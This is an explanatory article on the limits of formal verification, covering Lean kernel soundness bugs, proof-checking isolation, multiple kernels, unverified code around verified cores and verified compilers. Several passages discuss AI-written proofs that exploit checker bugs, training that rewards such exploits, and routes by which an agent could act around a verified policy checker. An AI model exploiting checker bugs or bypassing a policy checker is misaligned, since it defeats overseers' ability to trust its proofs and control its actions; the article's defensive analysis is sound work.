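People found more bugs once they were looking. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists fixes for three further soundness bugs and a possible fourth. On 21 August, another release fixed three more bugs that allowed a proof of False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who had used the company's internal models, reported all three. Two were in the kernel, and the third was an overflow in the runtime software that the kernel runs on.

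One of Selsam's bugs shows how subtle these faults can be. The kernel often has to test whether two expressions are equal by definition. Its test never accepts a false equality, but it can miss a true one, so it might confirm a = b and b = c but not a = c. To save time, the kernel also stored successful tests in a way that treated a and c as equal once the other two equalities were confirmed. Its result for a = c then depended on which tests it had already run. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026) reports that a specially constructed input could turn this inconsistency into a proof of False, even though a = c was true. The developers replaced the store with one that records only the exact pairs tested.

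### A mismatch outside the kernel

In September, the security company Trail of Bits published an invalid Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, only a few lines long, that still displayed the blue ticks marking an accepted proof. The company's researchers had found the underlying fault while testing GPT-5.6 on code review.

The fault concerned a function that extracts part of a text. When the starting position was very large, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original text. The kernel could prove the first result by ordinary calculation, and native evaluation supplied the second as an axiom. Together they imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction any statement can be proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

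The kernel reasoned correctly from a false axiom that the compiled code had supplied, so Trail of Bits stresses that this was not a kernel bug. The fault could therefore affect only proofs that use native evaluation, and the extra axiom appeared in the proof's list of axioms. A reader who checked that list would have seen that the proof depended on the compiler, which the ticks alone did not show. By contrast, the Collatz disproof exploited the kernel itself, so no extra axiom appeared in its list.

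The developers fixed the mismatch within five days of the report. Mismatches of this kind can exist wherever fast code replaces a logical definition.

### Honest mistakes and proofs built to deceive

These bugs give little reason to doubt ordinary mathematics in Lean. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) points out that all three of Selsam's findings need a deliberately constructed input. An honest mistake is very unlikely to produce the exact kind of expression that the kernel mishandles.

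The manual therefore separates honest proofs, whose writers are trying to create a valid proof but may make mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious category. This is sensible when developers train an AI system by rewarding every proof the checker accepts. A proof that exploits a bug earns the same reward as a genuine one, so training can reinforce the exploit whether or not the system intends to deceive.

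The danger is greatest when no genuine proof exists. Suppose that an AI finds a genuine proof of a statement with probability t and a bogus proof that the checker accepts with probability b. If it submits at most one proof, then the chance that an accepted proof is bogus is:

b / (b + t)

If t is 10% and b is one in a million, only about one accepted proof in 100,000 is bogus. As statements get harder, t falls, but b doesn't have to, because a proof of False can be used to prove any statement. If the statement is false, as when an AI has to prove its own faulty program safe, t is zero and every accepted proof is bogus.

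Some developers of tools for AI proofs nevertheless accept the risk. Axiom Math, for example, offers a fast proof-checking service that assumes the Lean environment behaves correctly. Its documentation, *verify proof*, says that "a sufficiently creative adversary" could make an invalid proof appear valid, and refers users with untrusted code to slower tools. The fast service may be reasonable for sorting through many candidate proofs, provided a stricter check follows before anyone relies on the result.

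### Checking a proof in isolation

The strictest of Lean's recommended checks uses a program called comparator, made by the organisation that develops Lean. A person or a trusted system first writes a "challenge" file, which contains the theorem's statement but no proof. The AI supplies a second file with the same statement and a proof. Comparator then works in stages:

1. It builds the AI's file inside a sandbox, because Lean files can contain programs that run during the build and might tamper with the computer.
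2. It exports the finished proof as plain data, which can't run anything.
3. Outside the sandbox, it compares the proved statement with the challenge, including every definition that the statement uses. A trick with notation fails here.
4. It confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. It passes the data to one or more kernels, all of which must accept the proof.

The weaker checks leave more to trust:

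| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Blue ticks in the editor | An unfinished proof of this theorem | Unfinished lemmas elsewhere and added axioms |
| List of axioms | Gaps, added axioms and native evaluation | Kernel bugs and theorems that bypassed the kernel |
| lean4checker, which sends the stored proofs through the kernel again | Theorems that bypassed the kernel | Kernel bugs, corrupted files and misleading notation |
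| Comparator with several kernels | Misleading notation, malicious programs and bugs that only some of the kernels have | Bugs that affect every kernel, a faulty sandbox and a wrong challenge |

Isolation would have protected against the bug of 22 July, since a program in the sandbox can't interfere with a kernel outside it. But the bug behind the Collatz disproof was in how the kernel handled proof data, and the data that triggered it passed out of the sandbox unchanged. One of the three further soundness bugs fixed on 10 August could also get past comparator, unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda.

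The advice has changed accordingly. An earlier version of *Validating a Lean Proof* said that comparator used only the official kernel, and suggested the tool for proof marketplaces and competitions with large rewards. The current version adds "unaligned AI" to that list and tells users to run several kernels whenever a proof might be malicious.

It isn't clear how many people follow this advice. In December 2025, Rute argued in *Does anyone use Comparator?* that tools of this kind were needed for exactly the cases where an AI supplies the proof, and wondered whether anybody was using the new one. The public *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* from lean-eval now accepts solutions only after comparator has verified them.

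### Several kernels and their ancestry

A second kernel helps most if its errors are unrelated to those of the first.

The Collatz disproof shows how independent kernels can accept the same invalid proof even if they share no bug, because one proof can exploit a different bug in each. The release notes *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) therefore recommend updating nanoda along with Lean. Old versions of a checker are particularly vulnerable because anyone, including an AI model that searches the web, can read about their bugs.

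An attack is even easier when one checker is derived from another. Lean4lean, a checker that Carneiro wrote in Lean itself, takes much of its design from the official C++ kernel. It had the same bug with nested data types because its code for them is a translation of the official code. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, the program is "not really an independent implementation" and probably shares other bugs. The translation was still useful because it let Carneiro prove things about an algorithm close to the one people use.

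Even independently written kernels can share a bug. Another of Selsam's bugs involved the test for whether an expression is a proposition, and nanoda, which was written independently, accepted the bogus proof. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean, which derives from Lean's own kernel, did not have that bug. Ancestry is therefore only a rough guide to which bugs two kernels share, because two programmers can misunderstand the same rule, and someone translating code may correct a mistake.

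Lean now has many kernels. Lean Kernel Arena, a public website, tests them on valid and invalid proofs. On 28 November 2026 it listed 36, including variants of the same program. One is written in COBOL and another in the typesetting language TeX. Nine of the 36 accepted at least one of the 97 invalid proofs. Lean's official kernel accepted none, and neither did nanoda or lean4lean, although the arena can't distinguish a rejection by nanoda from a crash.

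A developer's description of a checker is a poor substitute for such tests. vow-lean-kernel accepted two of the invalid proofs, although its developer calls it "sound-by-construction on what it accepts" (Lean Kernel Arena, *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"*).

The arena tests only for mistakes that somebody has already thought of, and developers can adjust their programs until they pass. The official kernel's perfect score is reassuring about old bugs but is only weak evidence against undiscovered ones. The arena also gives each checker only exported proof data, so it doesn't test the sandbox or the comparison of statements. When the project began in January, Breitner called it "only one puzzle piece" (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026).

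Requiring several kernels to agree can also block valid proofs. Lean4lean wrongly rejected seven of the arena's 150 valid proofs, and nanoda declined to process two. Each additional kernel increases this risk but makes it less likely that a false theorem gets through. For a safety guarantee, that is usually worthwhile, because someone can investigate a rejected proof before anyone depends on it.

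### Kernels with proofs of their own

A proof that the kernel is correct could rule out whole classes of bugs, including ones that no test covers. Carneiro has proved parts of lean4lean correct, and found a soundness bug in the official kernel in the process. The proof is far from complete. The largest gap is in the rules for user-defined data types, and the Collatz disproof relied on a bug in the same area. In July, lean4lean therefore had a bug in the part that had not been verified.

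Lean now comes with two kernels that its manual describes as verified: con-leche, written in Lean, and con-ron, written in Rust. Neither accepted an invalid proof in the arena's November tests. They declined three of the invalid proofs and six of the valid ones, so they don't yet handle everything the official kernel does.

A verified kernel has its own trusted base. The proof that it is correct must use the right description of Lean's logic, and another checker has to check that proof. If that checker is Lean's official kernel, a bug there could in principle let through a false proof that the new kernel is correct. This is unlikely to happen by accident, but it matters if an untrusted AI writes the proof. Also, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean's logic can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so a full soundness proof has to assume something stronger than that logic.

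Checking the proof in a different system reduces the circularity. Candle, a version of the proof assistant HOL Light, was proved sound in another assistant, HOL4, down to its machine code. A fault in HOL4 could still invalidate the result, but only if it affected this proof.

A proof also protects only the people who run the verified program. The MetaRocq project has had a verified kernel for Rocq for years, but Rocq's users normally run a different kernel, so the verified one did not prevent the seven proofs of a falsehood that Stérin found in March.

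## Unverified code around a verified core

Almost every program that people call verified contains some code that no proof covers. The line between that code and the proved code is the verification boundary. In PocketFlow, for instance, the program that accepts or refuses the agent's requests is inside the boundary, and the parser that reads those requests is outside.

The theorem usually rests on some assumptions about the unverified code around the core, for example that callers never ask for more data than a file contains, or that a saved record reaches the disk whole. That code has to make the assumptions true, but the proof checker never examines it. In the interview study *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), eight of 29 practitioners named connecting verified code to unverified components as a major challenge.

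Mistakes are especially common in four places:

- **Input parsing.** Files and network messages arrive as raw bytes, and unverified code often turns them into the structured data that the theorem is about.
- **Calls to the operating system.** Reading a file or sending a message can fail halfway, which the proof may not allow for.
- **Versions for other processors.** A library may contain several versions of one function, each using the special instructions of a different processor, and the proof may cover only one of them.
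- **The runtime.** This is the support code that manages memory and similar matters while a program runs.

### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

A distributed system often keeps copies of the same data on several servers, so that it can survive the failure of some of them. Keeping the copies consistent is notoriously difficult. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose developers had proved that their protocols do this correctly. They read the code, wrote tests, and ran the systems on a simulated bad network and a faulty disk. The search took more than eight months and turned up 16 bugs:

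| Part of the system | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

Five of the shim layer bugs involved communication, three involved the disk and three involved resource limits. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can deliver a message twice, so an old update could arrive again and overwrite a newer one. Verdi erased its old snapshot of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost both.

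One resource bug was in code generated from the verified part itself. When a recovering server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, a function in Verdi ran out of memory and crashed the server helping it catch up. The proof did not cover the function's memory use.

The most alarming bug made IronFleet's build tool report that programs had passed verification even if they asserted something false. The release included a solver that could not start because its libraries were for a different type of machine, and the build tool treated the resulting error message as a success. The part of the verifier that reasons about proofs was not at fault.

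The bugs were in interface code that was typically only a few hundred lines long, a tiny fraction of the trusted base. Fonseca and colleagues attribute this pattern to redundancy. A mistake in verified code survives only if a matching fault in the specification or the verifier hides it, whereas a single mistake in unverified code is enough to cause a bug. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code of the three systems, had no shim layer bugs.

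The proofs seem to have worked where the developers applied them. Fonseca and colleagues sampled 555 bug reports filed over a year for four unverified systems in real use, and found 12 protocol bugs. The comparison with verified systems is uneven, because the unverified ones were larger, did more and had far more users to report bugs. The study may also have missed faults deeper in the trusted base, because it concentrated on the systems' own code and specifications.

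Ordinary testing can find many bugs at the boundary. Fonseca and colleagues' tests for the unverified parts detect 13 of the 16 bugs, but the team designed the tests after finding those bugs, so they might do less well on a new system.

### lean-zip and the Lean runtime

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct. One of the main theorems is that decompression undoes compression:

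if data is smaller than 1,024³ bytes, then decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

This theorem is only about files that lean-zip's own compressor produced. Real decompression software also has to cope with damaged and hostile files.

In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan, who later reported the kernel bug behind the Collatz disproof, had a Claude agent look for faults in lean-zip. The main method was fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs to find failures. According to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me), Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation, in case the agent gave up when it learned that the code was verified. Sixteen fuzzers then ran for about 19 hours and completed 105,823,818 executions.

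They found no memory fault in the verified code but exposed two bugs outside it. One was in the archive parser, about which no theorems had been proved. The parser used the size given in a file's header without checking it, so a tiny file could make the program request more memory than the computer had and crash.

The other was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, meaning that a program could write past the end of the memory reserved for it. For extremely large requests, the runtime miscalculated the size and reserved far too little memory. The fault was in every version of Lean 4 up to that time, so it could affect other Lean programs too. A fix was pending when Gopinathan published the result.

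The clean result for the verified code is impressive, but the proofs explain only part of it. Lean's design prevents most memory faults even in programs with no theorems about them. The tools also looked mainly for crashes and memory faults, not wrong output, so the experiment hardly tested the property in the theorem above. It is better evidence about the boundary between verified and unverified code, because an AI agent needed less than a day to find a serious fault in code that the proofs assume is correct.

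### Thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs

Cryspen, a company that specialises in verified cryptography, develops the Rust libraries libcrux and hpke-rs. The messaging app Signal uses code from both. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), which calls the company CE Labs, reports thirteen vulnerabilities in the two libraries. Nine were in unverified code, and four were in specifications or proofs that were supposed to be verified.

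One of the nine bugs made the code handle byte order differently on different processors, which caused decryption failures in Signal. In another, a message counter could return to zero after about four billion messages, so a nonce would repeat with the same key. Repeated nonces were also the problem in WPA2.

Kobeissi sorts the vulnerabilities into five types, which Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* summarises:

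| Type of failure | What goes wrong | A bug that fits the description |
|---|---|---|
| Platform-specific code | A processor's instructions behave differently from the model used in the proof | The inconsistent byte order |
| Code that calls verified functions | It omits a required check or handles errors badly | A missing check during key exchange |
| Incomplete specification | It is consistent but lacks a rule that real use requires | Two valid forms of the same signature |
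| Code that joins verified parts | It uses the wrong order or the wrong variable | A signature check on the wrong data |
| Wrong specification or proof | The error survives because nobody has run the proof | A false statement about 12-bit numbers |

The last type needs more explanation, because a proof checker ought to catch a false proof. One example comes from ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key that should resist quantum computers. It compresses numbers to d bits and later expands them again. The standard's formula for expanding y is:

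Decompress(y) = ⌊(3329 × y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

The brackets mean "round down", so adding half the divisor first rounds to the nearest whole number. Cryspen's specification added 1,664 instead, the right constant for compression. With d = 1, it therefore expanded 0 to 832 rather than 0.

*We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, a post from Kobeissi's company Symbolic Software, exaggerates slightly in claiming that the specification is wrong for every input. The specification agrees with the standard on about 69% of inputs when d is 11, but is wrong on every input for the other values of d that the post lists.

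The specification for encryption also left out a required mathematical step. In both cases the Rust program was correct and the specification was wrong, so an attempt to prove that they matched would have failed and revealed the error. But the build system admitted the relevant module, meaning it accepted the module's statements without proof.

A third error was a lemma stating that 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, always fit in a single bit. The lemma was in a module that the build system skipped by default because its proofs were slow. Cryspen's status document nevertheless listed the module as verified for correctness. The remaining error was in an axiom that described multiplication on certain processors as multiplying a number by itself instead of by the second number.

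So the errors in the ML-KEM specification did not make the program compute wrong answers, but they showed that some of the proofs that users had reason to believe in had never passed a checker.

### Cryspen's reply

Kobeissi published the first findings on 5 February 2026. Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, before the post about errors in the specifications and proofs was published.

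Bhargavan mainly argues that verified projects have always had bugs in their unverified parts, and that Cryspen's experts have said so. Bhargavan cites HACL*, an older cryptographic library that Firefox and Linux use. Its 245,000 lines of verified source code generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly, and it has another 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years of use, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unverified lines, for example when they ran the library on processors the developers had not tested. Bhargavan doesn't give a total number of bugs, but the pattern resembles the one in the distributed systems.

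libcrux is younger, and only partly verified. Bhargavan acknowledges two recent bugs in it. One was in code for processors without a particular instruction, and the other was in unproved code that connects libcrux to HACL*. Bhargavan adds that nobody has yet found a bug in the verified parts, and that every change to the repository must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it.

Symbolic Software disputes both claims. It complains that the reply left out four of the six vulnerabilities then known, including the repeated nonce. It also reports that nothing in the repository turns on the option to check the slow modules. This account is more convincing than Bhargavan's general assurance because it names the settings, which anyone can look up. The claim about verified code is harder to judge. If nobody had run a module's proofs, a bug there was strictly speaking not in verified code,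 but Cryspen had called the module verified in its own document.

The two companies also quarrelled about how Cryspen handled the reports. Symbolic Software says that Cryspen blocked its account, closed its proposed fixes and later adopted them. Cryspen's advisory *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), published on the day of the reply, credits Kobeissi as the first to report two of the problems. In March, Symbolic Software's *CE Labs’ Approach to TLS* (2026) reported five more bugs in three other Cryspen projects.

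Both sides consider formal verification valuable, and both found most of the bugs in unverified code, which therefore needs as much testing and review as any other software. They agree that developers should state exactly what they have proved, and Bhargavan announced that Cryspen was revising its documentation to do this better. The two sides still disagree about whether Cryspen's earlier claims were honest and precise enough.

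### How Amazon describes its verified library

Kobeissi compared libcrux with AWS-LC, Amazon's cryptographic library, and found the same types of failure in both. Amazon managed them differently, by documenting the limits of its proofs more systematically and running the proofs automatically.

In an older version of its scope statement, AWS warns that only some algorithms are verified, and only on certain platforms. A table lists the functions, processors and caveats for each algorithm. For the encryption method AES-GCM, the proofs covered 256-bit keys on a few generations of Intel processor, and only data in whole blocks of 16 bytes. They also assumed that the functions that reserve memory work correctly.

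The guarantee also depends on assumptions where neighbouring components are proved with different tools. AWS assumes that a proof in one tool gives what the other needs, and that values pass correctly between the components. The WPA2 proofs left a similar gap between the handshake and the encryption. Writing down such assumptions helps reviewers see where errors could be, even though the assumptions remain unproved.

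Rerunning the proofs has not been very burdensome. In a presentation, AWS (2024) reported that the full run takes about 30 minutes and that every change must pass it before being merged. In 2023, about 16 of 616 proposed changes required repairs to the proofs. These figures cover a selection of algorithms, and a library with more proofs might take much longer. Cryspen skipped some modules because they were slow to verify.

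### A policy checker inside an agent framework

In an AI agent, the verified part may be a small program that checks each action against a policy, inside a much larger framework that nobody has verified. One example is LEANGUARD, the customer-service monitor, whose guarantee holds only if every consequential request passes through it. The framework around such a checker also has to carry out the same action that the checker approved, and refuse the action if the checker doesn't return a result. The code that does this is outside the verified boundary, and the bugs described above have close counterparts in it.

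If the framework interprets a request for the checker and the tool interprets it again, the checker may approve one action while the tool performs another. A framework may also have several routes to the same tool, such as a plug-in or a second agent, and the developers may have connected the checker to only one of them. The guarantee would then cover only that route.

IronFleet's build tool treated a crash as a success, and a framework that goes ahead when its checker crashes or times out would make the same mistake. LEANGUARD avoids a related error by refusing a request when a fact it needs is missing. Even a checker that never gives a wrong answer depends on its runtime, and a checker compiled from Lean would have depended on the runtime that had the overflow.

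The three studies cover databases, compression and cryptography, so their bug counts can't be used as estimates for agents. The general pattern probably carries over, because the checker's proof depends on conditions that the agent framework has to satisfy. Agent frameworks also often gain new tools, and each one can open a route around the checker that did not exist when the checker was proved correct. Developers can reduce the risk by sending every action through one short piece of code next to the checker and testing that code hard, as Fonseca and colleagues tested the shim layers.

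### What users need to be told

Users can't judge a product from the label "formally verified" alone. They need to know which files and functions the developers have verified, and which properties they proved. The number of successful proofs is a poor substitute for this information. Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, studied 2,005 verification tasks in 24 open-source projects. The projects used bounded model checking, an automatic method that examines every execution of a piece of code up to some limit.

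A typical task exercised 98% of the code within its own scope, but the share of the whole project that the tasks covered fell as projects grew. A claim that a large project has hundreds of successful proofs can therefore be true even when most of its code has none. The scope also depended on assumptions, since 63% of the tasks restricted the inputs and 31% replaced some functions with simpler models. In 35 cases, the property itself contained an error.

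The list of proved files also has to name the platforms. libcrux relies on unverified Rust library code for special processor instructions. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports that a verification project found library code of this kind that gave wrong results, and the Rust developers have since fixed it. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that strongly takes Kobeissi's side, says that 58.4% of libcrux's ML-KEM code had checked proofs and that the optimised version for the Arm processors in most phones had none.

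One remedy is to prove each version separately. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptographic library written entirely by language models, has assembly code for six processor families, with a Lean proof for each algorithm on each family. This removes the unverified versions but adds six descriptions of how processors behave, all of which must be right.

Users also need to know whether the developers rerun every proof, including the slow ones, on each change, and what happens if a proof fails. A proof of last year's code gives no assurance about a line added yesterday. If the build skips some proofs, the documentation should list them, and ideally the build system should generate that list, because people forget to update status files.

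Some projects already publish much of this. a16z crypto's *Trust boundary and review guide* covers part of the company's software for proving computations. It explains which arithmetic errors a theorem rules out and warns that the theorem does not make the compiler's output safe. The Beneficial AI Foundation has presented a tool that lists every axiom and skipped proof in a project, with a reason for each. A user of an agent with a verified policy checker would need the same kind of list, plus a list of every way the agent can act without going through the checker.

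## Compilers and translators: from verified text to running program

Before a policy checker can run, a compiler has to translate its source code into processor instructions. Developers usually prove properties of the source code, so their proof covers the running program only if the compiler preserves the code's meaning.

Compilers sometimes produce programs that don't behave as their source code specifies. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes one such bug in GCC, a widely used C compiler. The version that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 compiled a short function so that it reported 1 as greater than 255. If a shop's software made the same comparison to check that a customer's balance was greater than a price, a customer with $1 could buy something for $255, even if someone had proved that the source code forbids it.

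Leroy explains in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* why compiler bugs matter more for proved software than for tested software. Tests run the compiled program, so they can expose the compiler's mistakes as well as the programmer's, but a proof about the source code can't expose mistakes the compiler introduces.

### CompCert's theorem

CompCert translates most of the C language into assembly code, a readable form of a processor's instructions. Leroy's team wrote most of it in Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq, and proved there that it preserves meaning. If S is a source program and T is its compiled version, the theorem is:

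if compiling S succeeds and gives T, and S runs with behaviour B without any undefined operation, then T also runs with behaviour B

The behaviour B includes whether the program stops and all its input and output. An undefined operation is one that has no meaning in C, such as reading past the end of an array.

With this theorem, any proof that the source program S meets a specification of its behaviour also applies to the compiled program T, because T behaves in the same way. Nobody has to prove the specification again after compiling.

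The theorem allows CompCert to reject a program. Leroy notes that a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem but be useless. The theorem also does not cover programs that perform an undefined operation, so someone has to prove separately that the source code never does.

The version Leroy describes has 14 passes and uses eight intermediate languages between C and assembly code. Each pass has its own proof. If every pass preserves behaviour, so does the whole sequence.

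### What CompCert trusts

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) surveys the places where a mistake could lead to wrong code despite the proof, in the official compiler and two extended versions.

| What CompCert trusts | What an error there could do | Errors reported |
|---|---|---|
| The formal semantics of C | Compile the program correctly for a slightly different language from the one its author had in mind | A problem with bit-fields, a way of packing data, but no known wrong code |
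| Unverified steps before the proved passes | Give the proved passes a different program, which they then compile faithfully | Two, both affecting unusual programs |
| Coq's kernel and general axioms of logic | Let through a false theorem about the compiler | None that affected CompCert |
| Extraction from Coq to OCaml, and the OCaml compiler | Make the compiler that runs differ from the one in the proof | None known to cause wrong code |
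| Axioms about helper programs written in OCaml | Make the proof inconsistent, or lead the compiler into a case that the proof rules out | None |
| The formal semantics of the processor | Produce code that would be right only on an imaginary processor | Several, mostly wrong lists of registers |
| Unverified steps after the proved passes, including the assembler and linker | Write out different instructions from the ones in the proof | Most of the bugs |

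In one of the early-stage bugs, the proved passes faithfully compiled the wrong program. A C program can define an array called t with three elements, then define another t with four elements inside a function. When the function used the size of t on the same line as the new definition, CompCert took the size from the old one, which had three elements. The proved passes could not detect that this differed from what the programmer had written.

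The late-stage bugs were often simple slips. The proved passes produce a data structure that describes the instructions, which ordinary OCaml code then prints as text. One extended version of CompCert printed the instruction "nand" as "and", which gives the opposite result for every bit. Programs rarely need "nand", and the developers found the bug only by compiling random programs. Another bug, in an operation that copies blocks of memory, produced wrong code on four processor families without warning.

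An error in the description of a processor can have no effect until the compiler changes. Processors keep the values they are working on in a small number of registers, and CompCert's description lists which registers each complex operation overwrites. For three processor families, some of these lists were incomplete. This probably never caused wrong code, because CompCert kept nothing important in the registers missing from the lists. But a developer could have added an optimisation that used those registers, proved it correct, and released a compiler that produced wrong code.

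CompCert doesn't run inside Coq, so a tool called the extractor removes the proofs and turns the rest into OCaml, which an ordinary compiler then compiles. Monniaux and Boulmé think it unlikely that the extractor has a subtle bug that passes every test. However, CompCert may be the only major project that uses the extractor, in which case it gets little testing from other projects.

The axioms about helper programs carry a less obvious risk. For speed, CompCert leaves some decisions, such as which values to keep in registers, to programs written directly in OCaml. It can check their results, so the programs don't have to be correct. But Coq models each helper as a mathematical function, which always returns the same output for the same input. An OCaml program can store information from earlier calls and return a different output the second time. It could then be possible to prove in Coq that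 two outputs are equal when they aren't. Monniaux and Boulmé think this is unlikely to make CompCert produce wrong code, though they can't rule it out.

They conclude that researchers have paid a lot of attention to axioms and extraction, where nobody has found a bug that affects CompCert, and too little to the descriptions of processors. They mainly recommend checking those descriptions, and the rules for how separately compiled code fits together, against the machines that run the code.

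### What random testing found

Yang and colleagues tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the number each version printed at the end. Every program had only one correct answer, so if the numbers differed, at least one compiler was wrong, usually one whose number disagreed with the majority.

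The hard part was making sure each program had only one meaning. The C standard of the time had 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 cases in which a compiler could choose between several behaviours. Csmith had to generate programs that avoided all undefined behaviour and whose results didn't depend on the compiler's choices.

Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to 11 compiler teams, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Turning off optimisation, a common precaution, did not prevent 11 of the wrong-code bugs in GCC and LLVM.

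CompCert had bugs too, but in different places. Six were in the unverified steps before the proved passes, and one of them made a compiled program get the comparison −1 ≤ 1 wrong. Two others came from a description of the PowerPC processor that left out a limit on the size of a number. The assembler, which turns assembly code into machine code, caught those two. CompCert's main developer responded partly by extending the proof to cover the kind of conversion that had gone wrong.

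Yang and colleagues spent about six CPU-years testing CompCert. By early 2011, it was the only compiler in the study whose latest version had no wrong-code bugs that Csmith could find. They found no bugs in CompCert's middle passes, where the other compilers had many.

The comparison slightly favours CompCert, because it optimises less than GCC or LLVM and so has fewer chances to go wrong. Csmith's test programs also left out floating-point numbers, text strings, recursion and several other features of C, so the six CPU-years of testing did not cover those features. But 11 years later Monniaux and Boulmé again found no bugs in the proved parts. The two studies are strong evidence that the proof prevents the errors it covers.

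### Checking the output instead

A team can also leave the compiler unverified and check each program it produces, a method known as translation validation. A validator compares the source S with the compiled program T and answers yes or no. Leroy's condition for trusting it is:

if Validate(S, T) = yes, then T preserves the behaviour of S

If someone proves this about the validator, developers who discard every program it rejects get the same guarantee as from a verified compiler. This is attractive when the validator is much simpler than the compiler. The validator may reject correct programs, because no program can decide in every case whether two other programs behave the same way. Without a proof about the validator, its mistakes could let wrong code through.

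The seL4 team uses translation validation to check code that GCC has compiled. Trustworthy Systems' *Proving compilation correctness*, from the research group behind much of seL4's verification, describes three steps:

1. One tool translates the C source into a graph of simple operations, with a proof in Isabelle/HOL that the graph is faithful.
2. Another translates the machine code into the same kind of graph, with a proof in the proof assistant HOL4.
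3. A third program compares the two graphs with the help of automated solvers.

*A Deep Dive into seL4's Binary Verification Story* (Spinale, 2025) explains the comparison. For each function, a solver searches for an input on which the C version runs without error but the machine version gives a different result. If none exists, the two versions match. Loops are harder because they can repeat any number of times. A search program finds a possible correspondence between the two loops, and a proof by induction checks that it holds at every repetition. The search program doesn't have to be trusted, because this check rejects any wrong correspondence.

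*Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein) uses this approach to extend seL4's proof from 9,500 lines of C to the machine code. Like the original proof, it leaves out the hand-written assembly routines and the operations that control hardware. For the code it covers, the trusted base no longer includes GCC, but it does include the comparison program, the solvers and the formal descriptions of the processors.

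Trustworthy Systems reports this result only for the ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V versions of seL4. For x86-64, the type of processor in most desktop computers, Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists a proof only of the C code. The ARMv7 check covers every function in the C proof at a low level of optimisation, and many but not all of them at a higher level.

The checking tool also needs upkeep. In September 2025, Spinale's list of remaining work included catching up with changes in seL4 and GCC, and a new version of the tool was unfinished. An unmaintained check is less dangerous than an unmaintained compiler, though, because it will probably reject unfamiliar code rather than wrongly approve it.

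### Why seL4 doesn't use CompCert

Gernot Heiser, seL4's lead designer, explains that compiling seL4 with CompCert "would not give us a complete proof chain" (quoted in Monniaux and Boulmé). The seL4 proofs are in Isabelle/HOL and CompCert's is in Coq, which uses a different logic. More importantly, the two projects have separate formal descriptions of C, and Heiser can't be certain that they agree.

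To see why this matters, write C₁ for C as the seL4 proof describes it and C₂ for C as CompCert describes it:

- seL4: the source code, read as C₁, meets the specification;
- CompCert: the compiled code behaves like the source code, read as C₂.

These two theorems say nothing about whether the compiled code meets the specification unless the source code means the same under C₁ and C₂.

CompCert and the seL4 proof use different descriptions of C. An operating system has to manage memory in ways that the C standard leaves to the system, and CompCert's more abstract model of memory doesn't easily accommodate this. Some of what seL4 does could therefore be undefined under CompCert's description, in which case CompCert's theorem would guarantee nothing. The seL4 team's check avoids this problem by using the same description of C as the main proof.

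There were also practical reasons not to use CompCert. In *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (2021), Heiser mentions that its front end is unverified, that it produces slower code for seL4, and that industry prefers GCC.

### From program to proof language

Some translators work in the opposite direction, translating an ordinary program into a proof language, where someone proves things about the result. The proof applies to the ordinary program only if the translation is faithful. The ordinary program still needs a compiler to run, so both the translator and the compiler are in the trusted base.

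Cryspen's hax, a translator of this kind, turns Rust programs, including parts of libcrux, into F\* and several other proof languages. Bhargavan, Buyse and colleagues acknowledge in *hax* that they "do not yet provide formal guarantees" that the translations are correct. Instead, they run the same tests on the Rust program and, where possible, on its translation, and compare the results.

Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, argues that this isn't enough. The paper presents five small cryptographic programs that compile, pass ordinary tests and go through hax without warnings, although each has a security-relevant property that the proof misses. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* reports that three of them also passed F\*'s full check:

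- In one, arithmetic overflow stops the program in the F\* model. In the optimised Rust version, the number silently wraps round and the program continues with a wrong result.
- In another, the programmer had added a false assumption that contradicted the code, so F\* accepted the rest of the proof.
- The third used an operation that rotates the bits of a number. hax's library declares this operation without describing what it does, so F\* knows only what type of result it gives.

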